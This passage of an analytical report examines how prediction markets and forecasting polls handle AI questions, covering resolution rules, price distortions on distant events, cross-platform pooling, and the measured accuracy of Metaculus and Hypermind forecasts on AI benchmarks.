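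Polymarket has listed similar contracts on which company's model leads the LM Arena ranking. When a result is disputed, a Kalshi employee decides whether the event meets the rules, while Polymarket puts the question to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each voter tries to predict how the others will vote, and the correct answer is usually the obvious guess. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the process has really failed only once, over a US mineral deal with Ukraine. Voters would need to use much more judgment to settle a contract on whether AGI has arrived than one based on a public ranking.

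Both sites mostly lack the big AI questions, which take a long time to resolve or are hard to define. Astral Codex Ten's examples are whether the AI bubble will burst, whether larger models will lead all the way to AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned. Manifold covers more of these questions because its users can create their own, like those on ARC-AGI-3 and general AI described earlier. It uses an automated market maker, so even a question with two traders has a price, and it is easy to mistake a nearly empty market for a busy one. In the worked example with b at $100, one person with $22.31 could move the forecast from 50% to 60%.

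### Why prices on distant events are unreliable

A share in a distant event ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose someone thinks an AI milestone has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and a Yes share pays $1 if it does, but only at the end of that time. At 4% interest, 30 cents in ten years is worth 0.30/1.04¹⁰ today, or about 20 cents. This person won't pay more than that for the share, even though they think the chance is 30%.

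A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, values a Yes share that would pay $1 in ten years at 0.30/1.04¹⁰, or 20 cents. The same trader values a No share at 0.70/1.04¹⁰, or 47 cents, and will buy one only if the Yes price is above 53 cents. If everyone agreed on 30%, the price could stay anywhere between 20 and 53 cents for years, because nobody would have a reason to trade.

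Long-running markets tend to make unlikely events look too likely. If an event has a 2% chance and the Yes price is 10 cents, a trader can buy No for 90 cents and expect 98 cents back. Over one year that is a return of almost 9%. Over ten years it is less than 1% a year, so she would do better with a savings account. SciCast's traders, who used points, also had little to gain from small corrections to extreme forecasts. Moving a forecast from 98% to 99% risked 100 points for a possible gain of about 1.5, while risking the same 100 points to move a forecast from 1% to 51% could gain 566.

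Traders can sell before the contract resolves, which helps if others come to agree with them within a year or two, but their return then depends on other people's opinions rather than on the event. An exchange can also pay interest on the money behind each share, which would remove most of the problem if the rate matched what people earn elsewhere. Laskey and colleagues point out that an exchange can also free money that is no longer at risk. Someone who has paid $7 for a contract worth $10 if A happens and $3 for one worth $10 if it doesn't is certain to get $10 back. A simple system still locks up that money until A resolves, but SciCast's software released it for other trades.

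Paying interest to traders doesn't fix contracts on catastrophes. If AI kills everyone, nobody collects on a correct Yes share, so the share is worthless to a buyer whether they put the chance at 20% or 0.1%. A low price is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

Milder versions of this problem affect questions about powerful AI in general. Suppose a trader believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, and that a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it did, perhaps because goods had become plentiful or because her bank might have failed. Ignoring interest, a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to her, while a dollar kept in cash is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. She should therefore pay at most 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents, for the share. A trader with the same forecast who expects to lose their job to AI might pay over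 30 cents as insurance, because a dollar would be worth more to them if AGI arrived. Nobody can tell from the price alone which kind of trader has more influence on it.

Prediction polls avoid the interest problem because forecasters don't put up money, but points are no more use than dollars after an extinction.

### Markets against polls on the same questions

Economists have often expected markets to beat polls, because traders with better information can profit by correcting a wrong price. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reported more complicated results from the first large experiment comparing the two. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment Project volunteers to an order-book market or to prediction polls, in which they worked alone or in teams. Both groups forecast the same 261 geopolitical questions over two years.

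Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest in the early months of long-running questions. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that a forecasting tournament with polls can give just as much as a market (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

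Traders in this experiment bet play money and were ranked by their earnings. Scientific American notes that prices might have been better with real money and thousands of traders rather than hundreds. The busiest contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket now have both, so the result may not apply to them. It seems more relevant to a contract on an obscure AI benchmark with a few dozen traders.

Metaculus's Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, but it doesn't weight forecasters by past performance or recalibrate the result. This puts it somewhere between the plain average and the improved team polls, so the experiment doesn't show whether Metaculus would beat a market on the same questions.

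Who makes the forecasts may matter more than whether they use a market or a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared small groups of elite forecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large, in both markets and polls. The elite groups were clearly more accurate in both, and their advantage was much larger than the difference between markets and polls. An operator with a limited budget might therefore improve accuracy more by recruiting good forecasters than by replacing a poll with a market.

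Prediction markets have had mixed results against statistical models. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) examined 16 markets on US flu hospitalisations that resolved between January and May 2026. Their average Brier score of 0.154 put them in roughly the bottom quarter of the models in FluSight, a collection of flu forecasts. When the researchers mixed the market price with FluSight's combined forecast, they got the best Brier score by giving the price no weight. But *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports the opposite result for next-day temperatures. AI systems have trouble improving on market prices. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 entries in ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown.

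Combining a market with another method can also be more useful than using either alone. In the 2020 US presidential election, market prices were more accurate than a statistical model months before the vote, and the model was more accurate near the end, according to *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021). The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either over all states and days, with a Brier score of 0.1499, even though it can't beat both on any single state and day. It did better overall because the market and the model made their large errors in different states. Averaging a market price and a Metaculus forecast might also improve accuracy for AI, but only if both platforms use the same question and their forecasters make different mistakes.

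## How forecasting platforms are linked to one another

Forecasting platforms are linked through joint projects, copied questions, search tools and dashboards. No organisation appears to run a formal network of them. Platforms can share the wording of a question, their current forecasts, the data needed to score past forecasts, their forecasters, or one combined number. Most links involve only one or two of these.

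| Link | What passes between platforms | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project by Metaculus and Good Judgment (2022) | Wording of ten questions, with a plan to compare results | Forecasters and forecasts |
| Metaculus questions copied to Manifold by a bot | Wording | Forecasts, scoring and rulings |
| Accuracy comparisons on matched questions | Past forecasts and outcomes | Usually the exact wording |
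| Metaforecast, a search engine | Current forecasts | Wording and forecasters |
| AGI Timelines Dashboard | Current forecasts, merged into a combined number | Wording and forecasters |

Metaculus and the forecasting company Hypermind have also run parallel questions on AI, and ForecastBench draws questions from several platforms to test AI systems.

The platforms don't formally share forecasters through any of these links, but people can join as many sites as they like. A platform could also recruit from another's leaderboard. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets and polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters, so a strong record on one type of site should be evidence of skill on the other. Comparing records across sites is harder, because each platform has its own scores and people often use different usernames. In 2023 one forecaster proposed a single public profile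 showing a person's results from every site. A commenter objected that people could improve their average Brier score by choosing easy questions.

### The 2022 collaboration between Metaculus and Good Judgment

In 2022 Good Judgment Inc and Metaculus announced their first joint project. Superforecasters on Good Judgment's platform and Pro Forecasters on Metaculus would answer the same ten questions, forecasting from one to 100 years ahead. The questions used measures from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics on subjects such as health, energy and technology. A grant from the philanthropic Future Fund paid for both groups' forecasts.

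Identical wording removes the most common problem in comparing platforms, which is that their questions differ in definitions or deadlines. If the Superforecasters had said 30% and the Pros 50%, the gap would have come from the forecasters themselves, the information they shared with each other, or the way each platform combined their answers.

The two organisations planned to share their results and lessons, but neither seems to have published a comparison of the Superforecasters and the Pros, so outsiders cannot tell where the two groups agreed. Metaculus's *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) compares the Pros with Metaculus's public tournament on the same measures.

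The public tournament had 30 questions, and the Pros answered 20 of them. Metaculus picked ten of those 20, and Good Judgment picked the other ten, which were presumably the shared questions. For each question, forecasters predicted the value of a measure in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The Pros had to be in the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters, with at least 75 resolved questions, a year's experience, forecasts on several subjects and a habit of explaining their reasoning. At least ten Pros answered each of their questions, while the public tournament, which was open to more than 2,000 people, attracted an average of 19 per question.

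Metaculus wrote the rules to last a century. For most questions, it uses the first credible figure from Our World in Data and ignores later revisions. If Our World in Data stops publishing a measure, Metaculus can use another source or void the question. It also voids the question if humanity goes extinct or no longer has a developed society, so the forecasts for 2122 are mostly forecasts for futures in which civilisation survives. If a second platform counted extinction as zero, people with the same beliefs would give it very different answers, so the two platforms would need to agree on this rule before comparing forecasts.

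Some of the forecasts for 2025 can now be checked. The table compares the median Pro forecast and the Metaculus Prediction from the public tournament with later figures.

| Measure for 2025 | Pros | Public | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (billion tonnes) | 38.1 | 36.2 | 38.1 (projection) |
| Nuclear warheads in stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,380 | about 9,614 |
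| Fastest supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations a second) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| People in liberal democracies | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion | about 0.6 billion |
| Deaths from terrorism | 19,000 | 20,000 | 5,582 |
| Largest AI training run (total operations) | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

This is a rough check rather than a score. It ignores how wide the forecast ranges were, and some later figures come from sources other than Our World in Data. The terrorism figure, for example, comes from the Global Terrorism Index, whose definitions may explain part of the gap.

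The two groups gave similar answers on most measures. Their median forecasts for the world population in 2025 were 8.18 and 8.21 billion, compared with an estimate of about 8.2 billion. They differed more on carbon dioxide emissions, which the public expected to fall and the Pros correctly expected to rise slightly.

On the other six measures in the table, both groups missed in the same direction. The public forecast for the largest AI training run was about eight times too low, and the Pros' was about 17 times too low. The geometric mean of the two is still about 11 times too low, which is more accurate than the Pros' forecast but less accurate than the public's.

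Whether the Pros or the public forecast AI investment in 2025 more accurately depends on what counts as investment. The Pros expected $340 billion and the public $489 billion, both in 2021 dollars. Stanford's AI Index reports about $345 billion of private investment, or very roughly $290 billion in 2021 dollars, which is closer to the Pros' forecast. It also reports about $582 billion of total corporate investment, or very roughly $490 billion in 2021 dollars, which is closer to the public's forecast.

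The comments in Metaculus's report help explain why separate groups make similar mistakes. The forecasters anchored their economic growth forecasts to the International Monetary Fund's projections and stayed close to the United Nations' figures for population. The Pros often changed their forecasts after reading each other's comments, and consulted other Metaculus questions. The Superforecasters worked on a separate platform but could read the same UN projections.

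There are no outcomes yet to check the 2122 forecasts against, and the forecasts are extremely wide. The population estimates run from 500 million to 20 billion, with a 16% chance of a figure below that range. One Pro described his forecast for nuclear warheads as nearly uniform, meaning he considered almost any number about equally likely. If the Superforecasters' curves for 2122 turned out to match, this would show that two careful groups were uncertain in the same way, but it would be very little evidence of accuracy.

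### Copied questions and matched comparisons

The programmer David Glidden wrote a bot, MetaculusBot, that copied some Metaculus questions to Manifold, putting the same questions on both platforms. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared Manifold's price with Metaculus's Community Prediction on the copied Yes or No questions that had resolved, using a Brier score averaged over time.

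Metaculus did better than Manifold, but it also had more forecasters, and the author wondered whether Manifold would have led with as many. Within Manifold, though, questions with more forecasts didn't clearly have better scores. One reason may be that a single trader with enough play money can move a price a long way, so the number of traders is a poor guide to how much thought went into the price.

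Manifold's traders could also open the original question and see Metaculus's Community Prediction. If it was more accurate than the Manifold price, a trader could expect to profit by moving the price towards it. Metaculus's lead suggests that too few traders did this on the copied questions.

A copied question can also end up with different rules from the original. Manifold's version of the question on the first general AI system kept the 75% minimum for every exam subject after Metaculus dropped it. From then on, the two forecasts could differ because of the rules as well as opinions about AI.

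Analysts have to compare forecasts from the same days, because forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches. Suppose a poll gives an event 60% for 80 days and 95% for the last 20, and the event happens. The poll's average Brier score over the 100 days is 0.129. A market that opens only for the last 20 days and stays at 90% scores 0.010, which looks far better, but the poll scored 0.0025 over those same 20 days and beat the market. The Metaculus and Manifold comparison avoided this problem because it covered only the period when both questions were open.

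Matching questions that different people wrote is harder than using copies of the same question. *Good Judgment*, a collection of posts from Astral Codex Ten, describes a search through Metaculus, Manifold, Good Judgment, INFER, Kalshi and Polymarket that found only 55 good geopolitical questions about 2024 with many forecasters. Too few of the questions were numeric to compare the platforms on those. The conclusion was to trust Metaculus more than Manifold for now. Metaculus also looked good against the Superforecasters, but differences in question wording may have caused some of that advantage.

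With so few questions, only a large difference in accuracy can be distinguished from luck. Suppose the difference between two platforms' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. Over 55 questions, the average difference then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.026. If one platform is truly better by 0.02, which would be a useful advantage, a study needs about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if many of the questions depend on the same events.

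A few other comparisons exist, but their results are limited:

- Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares Superforecasters with Polymarket on central bank meetings and reports that the Superforecasters were more accurate. Good Judgment included every day for which both sides had a forecast, which guards against picking favourable dates. But the company was testing its own product, and interest-rate decisions have little in common with AI progress.
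- Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* is a progress report on a project that matched 43 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. The team calculated log and Brier scores over the periods the platforms had in common. It had found and fixed several errors in the data, and it was still checking for others before reporting any results.
- A student asked on Manifold whether his thesis would find Polymarket significantly more accurate than Manifold. He planned to use at least 150 pairs of markets with identical rules and to compare prices one week before resolution. Traders gave this a 44% chance, which may say as much about his sample size as about the two sites.

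Anyone can compare platforms on the website brier.fyi, formerly called Calibration City. A commenter on Manifold noted that Polymarket looked more accurate than Manifold there, but that the two platforms' scores may come from different questions. The developer of brier.fyi says he also has log scores for a few hundred matched markets, which would be a better basis for a ranking.

None of these comparisons focuses on AI. They give some reason to prefer Metaculus to Manifold in general, but much less reason to give any one platform a particular weight in a combined forecast about AI.

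### Metaforecast and the AGI Timelines Dashboard

Forecasts on an AI question may be spread across ten sites. Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) built Metaforecast, a free search engine, so that people could search them all in one place. When they introduced it in 2021, it covered more than ten platforms and about 2,100 open questions, about 1,200 of them from Metaculus. It fetched new forecasts every day, and users could search the questions by keyword.

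Metaforecast doesn't combine the forecasts it finds. If a search returns three questions about the same AI milestone, users must read the rules of each to see whether they match. The first version also left out past forecasts and showed no estimates for numeric or date questions, so it excluded Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which are probably the ones most people would look for.

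Metaforecast rates each result from one to five stars. In the original scheme, a Metaculus question got two stars with fewer than 100 forecasts, three with 100 to 300, and four with more. The Superforecasters' questions got four stars, and Polymarket's got three if more than $1,000 was available for trading and two otherwise. These ratings came from the opinions of people who knew the platforms. Sempere and Gooen hoped to base them on accuracy eventually, but the platforms' questions differ in difficulty, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. QURI expected to support Metaforecast for at least a year, so anyone who uses it now may want to check when it last updated a forecast.

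Goodheart Labs' AGI Timelines Dashboard merges forecasts from several platforms, including Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, into one estimate of when AGI will arrive. This is difficult because the questions take different forms. A date question on Metaculus produces a probability distribution over possible dates, while a market on "AGI before 2030" produces a single probability.

The natural common scale for comparing forecasts across platforms is the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. A forecast given as a probability distribution over arrival dates already contains these probabilities. A market with one deadline provides the probability for that year only, so whoever builds a dashboard combining the forecasts has to guess the probabilities for other years.

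Suppose that at the start of 2027, traders on a prediction market put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, it is about 11%, since 0.89³ is about 0.7, and the median arrival date is late 2032. If the yearly chance instead halves after 2029, the same 30% forecast implies a median in 2035. The nearly three-year difference comes entirely from the assumption about later years, which the traders did not forecast.

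Different definitions cause a worse problem. Suppose the median is 2028 for a weak definition of general AI and 2034 for a strict one. Averaging them gives 2031, which isn't a forecast for either event. The forecasters may agree completely about the future of AI but be answering different questions. If the weak question then resolves and drops out of the average, the combined date jumps to 2034, even though AI has just made progress.

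The combined forecast also depends on how the questions are weighted. If Metaculus supplies two of four questions and each counts equally, Metaculus has half the influence. Giving each platform the same weight avoids this but treats a market with a few dozen traders like a poll with thousands of forecasters. A dashboard can still be useful for following changes, as long as its set of questions stays the same. If all the curves move two years earlier in one month, the forecasters have probably reacted to some news, even if the questions define AGI differently.

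### How much pooling platforms can help

The formula for pooling people also works for pooling platforms. Suppose n platforms forecast the same question. Their errors have the same variance, v, and any two platforms' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is nv + n(n − 1)rv, because there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rv each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

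variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

| Platforms | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50v | 0.75v | 0.90v |
| 4 | 0.25v | 0.63v | 0.85v |
| 10 | 0.10v | 0.55v | 0.82v |

With a correlation of 0.8, the average of four platforms still has a variance of 0.85v. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by only 8%. Four such platforms reduce the variance about as much as 1.2 independent ones would, and adding more platforms cannot bring it below 0.8v.

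Averaging across platforms, like averaging within a single crowd, doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by a misleading news report that users of every platform have read.

Copying also raises the correlation between platforms' errors. Suppose platforms A and B start with independent errors of variance v, and B's users then move their forecast halfway towards A's. B's new forecast is the average of the two original ones, so its error variance falls to 0.5v and B becomes more accurate. But the correlation between A's and B's errors rises from 0 to 0.71. A reader who then averages A's forecast with B's new one gives A's original forecast three-quarters of the weight and B's original a quarter, for an error variance of 0.625v. The reader would do better to use B's new forecast alone, because it already weights the two original forecasts equally.

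Trading can link markets even if nobody copies anything. Suppose a Yes share costs 60 cents on one exchange and 66 cents on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first and No on the second for 60 + 34 = 94 cents. If both contracts resolve the same way, she receives $1 whatever happens. Her purchases push the Yes price up on the first exchange and down on the second until fees use up the profit. The two prices are then nearly a single forecast, and a dashboard that counts both gives it double weight.

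Such a gap can also persist because the contracts have slightly different rules. The trader loses all 94 cents if the first contract resolves No and the second resolves Yes. If the chance of this is 6%, and the reverse can't happen, her expected profit is zero: 0.94 × 6 − 0.06 × 94 = 0. A 6-point gap between two AGI contracts may therefore mean only that traders think one definition is a little easier to meet than the other.

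Adding a platform can make the average worse. Suppose platform A's typical error is 10 percentage points and platform B's is 13. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the plain average has a typical error of 9.3 points and beats A. If the correlation is 0.8, the average's error rises to 10.9 points, which is worse than using A alone. In this example, the plain average beats A only if the correlation is below about 0.5. An average that gives B less weight can still beat A up to a correlation of 0.77, the ratio of the two errors. Above that, giving B any positive weight makes the forecast less accurate than A alone.

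Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of r for AI questions, and it is difficult to measure. Even with 50 matched questions and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.88. On yes-or-no questions, chance also pushes the measured correlation up. If two platforms both correctly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.6 even though neither made a mistake. No method of pooling can remove this chance element from the Brier score.

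The Metaculus figures for 2025 are consistent with a high correlation, since both groups missed in the same direction on six of seven measures. But they are only weak evidence about separate platforms, because both groups used the same site and there were only seven measures.

### One shared forecast or several

Combining several platforms' forecasts for the same AI milestone into a single public number makes it harder for a minister or journalist to pick the one that suits their argument. Linking the platforms also improves coverage. In 2021, Metaculus had more than half of the questions on Metaforecast, but about 900 were on other platforms.

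People on a second platform may also catch mistakes. In Metaculus's report on the Our World in Data questions, some forecasters considered economic growth per person of up to 40% a year until 2122, which the report equates with 78,000 times today's output. A century of 40% growth would multiply output by about 400 trillion, while a factor of 78,000 needs growth of about 12% a year. Somebody who had to reconcile these figures with another group's forecast would probably have noticed the mismatch.

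But a group can catch another group's mistake only if it forecasts separately. If it starts from the other group's number, it is likely to stay near it. A combined number can also hide the disagreement that prompts people to look for mistakes. Forecasts of 10% and 50% average 30%, and so do forecasts of 29% and 31%. The gap in the first pair is a reason to check whether one group knows something the other doesn't or whether their rules differ, but a reader who sees only the average won't know the gap exists.

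Platforms can get most of the benefits of both approaches by sharing some things and not others. Common wording, outcomes and past forecasts make comparisons possible, and sharing them after a question closes doesn't reduce independence. Sharing live forecasts can, so for important AI questions, each platform could collect its first forecasts without showing the others' numbers, publish them all on the same day, and only then let people revise. Readers could also see a combined forecast beside the separate ones, but only where the definitions match. The 2022 project had much of this design, with identical questions and separate groups, but it didn't publish both groups' forecasts side by side, which would be easy to do even now.

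## The record of public platforms on AI questions

Platforms publish overall accuracy scores, but most of the questions they score are about politics, economics or sport. The best evidence on AI comes from forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 and from a few analysts who scored Metaculus's AI questions separately.

### The forecasts commissioned in 2019

Open Philanthropy paid two platforms for forecasts about AI. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, it recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus in July 2019 for forecasts on the future of machine learning. It also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, which runs prediction markets with play money, to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament. Forecasters on both platforms answered the same questions in parallel, covering hardware and supercomputing, benchmarks, research trends,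 and economic and financial impact.

Metaculus opened a public contest on 9 December 2020. Its *Forecasting AI Progress* describes the contest as three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the short, medium and long term, with $50,000 in prizes. The top five forecasters in each round shared a pool of $7,000 to $9,000, the top five overall shared $20,000, and the writers of the five best essays shared $6,500. The prizes presumably encouraged careful work, but paying only the top five also gave entrants a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

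In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus forecasts but not the Hypermind ones, so we can't tell from his results which platform did better. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. He used the Metaculus Prediction, the more complicated aggregate that Metaculus has since retired, as it stood when each question closed.

The average log score on the AI questions was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numeric and date questions. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. If the logarithms are natural, the AI forecasts typically put about twice as much probability density on the actual outcome as an even spread would, compared with almost nine times as much across the site. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above 0. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance.

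Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected to the 70% figure in a comment on the forum copy of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice, which gives each total its true probability, beats a forecast that gives every total the same probability only when the sum is from 5 to 9. That happens two-thirds of the time. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how good the forecasts were. The average score is more informative, though Mühlbacher's objection about questions that closed long before they resolved applies to it too. He expected that averaging the scores over each question's life would change the numbers but lead to similar conclusions.

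In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn (2022) had reached a more favorable conclusion, when fewer questions had resolved. He examined 22 resolved questions and found decent accuracy and calibration.

### Which way the forecasts missed

If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall below the forecasters' 10th percentile, half below their median, and so on. Prieto found no significant departure from this pattern across all 69 resolved questions, but with so few questions, his test could miss a gap of up to about 16 percentage points.

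The overall result also obscures errors in opposite directions. AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain that difference.

Prieto suggests that AI may improve quickly on well-defined tests while its economic effects and the attention it receives lag behind, but sees problems with this explanation. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

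Metaculus's Our World in Data forecasts for 2025 were also too high for the fastest supercomputer, but far too low for the largest AI training run. A crowd can therefore overestimate supercomputers in general while underestimating how much computing power AI companies buy.

The biggest surprises in the commissioned forecasts concerned computing power, economic indicators, and the best scores on text and image benchmarks. Prieto saw no common cause and didn't think they were near misses, such as a new paper beating the record the day before a question resolved. When an outcome fell below the forecasters' median, it was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, outcomes would land between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th, so the forecasters had given far too little probability to low outcomes.

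Accuracy wasn't correlated with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question, or with the number of forecasts. This isn't surprising if the forecasters' errors were correlated.

Prieto also found no sign that forecasts got worse when more time passed between a question's closing and its resolution, but his data are also compatible with a large decline in accuracy over longer periods. The 95% interval for the effect on the log score runs from −0.002 to +0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, an extra year could lower the score by as much as 0.73, which is more than the average score.

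An earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 had better results. Its forecasters, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, scored an average of 1.766 on numeric and date questions. They may have been more skilled, but only 11 such questions had resolved, and those questions may have been easier.

### Two wider analyses of Metaculus

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, studied 64 questions: 41 with Yes or No answers, 16 numeric and 7 about dates. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answer was likely to be obvious.

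The Yes or No forecasts had a Brier score of 0.203. Together they implied that about 17.5 of the 41 events would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events happening. Someone who gave every event a 27% chance, the rate at which they actually happened, would have scored slightly better than the crowd, at 0.196. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but the crowd evidently had trouble telling which events would happen.

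Progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight of the 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight. But only two outcomes fell within the range to which the crowd gave a 50% probability. If the crowd were well calibrated, about eight would be expected to fall within that range, and the chance of two or fewer doing so would be about 0.2%, assuming the questions were independent.

Some of these surprises had little to do with AI research. Dillon found that scores on some benchmarks had barely moved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, bitcoin miners' demand for graphics chips pushed up prices and threw off a forecast.

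On the date questions, the crowd had, if anything, expected events too early. Six of the seven resolved dates were earlier than the crowd's median, but this doesn't show that people underestimated progress, because most events that would happen late hadn't happened by 2021 and so weren't in the sample. Dillon therefore also looked at the unresolved questions. The crowd had given five events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then, and only two had, although he thought a third question perhaps should have resolved too.

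Two years later, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction on AI questions and called this close to random. Metaculus (2023) replied by analyzing the larger sample that it also used to compare its two aggregates. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on the 64 Yes or No questions in this sample, which are not the same 64 that Dillon studied. That was better than the 0.25 for always answering 50% and the average of 0.33 for guessing probabilities at random.

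Metaculus also ran a simulation in which every Community Prediction was exactly right about the chance of Yes. Even then, the crowd would have scored worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but a calibrated crowd can still know very little. By a rough calculation, a calibrated crowd that gave the likelier answer about 71% on every question would score about 0.207, with a standard error of about 0.024 over 64 independent questions. The crowd's lead of 0.043 over always answering 50% is less than two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain.

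The evidence from numeric and date questions is stronger. The Community Prediction's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve, and Metaculus calculated that luck would produce this advantage less than 0.1% of the time. But a flat curve is easy to beat, because question writers usually choose a range wide enough to include unlikely values, and a flat forecast puts most of its probability on them. A simple extension of the past trend would be a more demanding comparison.

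The critic's later analysis, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, reached a figure close to Metaculus's. It gives the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.210 on AI questions, the same score a forecaster would get by assigning a 54.2% probability to the correct answer every time.

Prieto, Dillon and Metaculus all found that forecasts beat always answering 50% or drawing a flat curve, mostly by a modest margin. All three analyses also contain evidence that numeric forecasts were too confident, though for Metaculus's own analysis it comes from Mühlbacher's remarks about the worst-scoring questions. The studies disagree about the direction of the errors. Dillon found weak signs that people expected too much progress, while Prieto found that they expected too little on benchmarks and too much elsewhere. This may be because Dillon's yes-or-no questions were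 mostly about specific developments and had a median length of only 77 days. The studies also share some questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### Benchmark forecasts on Hypermind

The clearest failure came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up on Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results.

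| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

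The forecasters had given very low probability to the MATH and MMLU results. In 2021, when the best MATH score was 6.9%, they expected a score above 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress, but AI reached that level in 2022.

The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, so a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the question had resolved then. The forecasters' worst mistake was making the distribution too narrow. Benchmark records can jump like this when one group publishes a new system, so forecasters needed to give some probability to a very large improvement.

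Hypermind's software was partly responsible, because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result if he'd had more freedom. He thought more freedom would probably have made no difference for MATH. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group used software without such limits, and the score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

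The following year's forecasts were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a best MATH score of 69.6% in June 2023. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, according to a comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. In the forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022, these results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He judged Metaculus's forecasts from the same day slightly better than his own.

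Hypermind's forecasters had another month to gather information and did worse overall. Their MATH distribution included the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had argued that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. He ranked Hypermind last of the five forecasters and groups he compared. Another participant wondered whether the aggregate still contained forecasts that nobody had updated. This ranking covers only two benchmarks, but it suggests that a platform's software and its users' attention can matter as much as the formula that combines their forecasts.

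### Scores since 2024

There seems to be no comparable analysis of AI questions that resolved between 2024 and 2026 on Metaculus, Kalshi or Polymarket, and it is unclear whether one exists for Manifold or the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The detailed studies therefore mostly cover forecasts from before ChatGPT. Recent evidence comes from a public survey and from market studies that don't report AI results separately.

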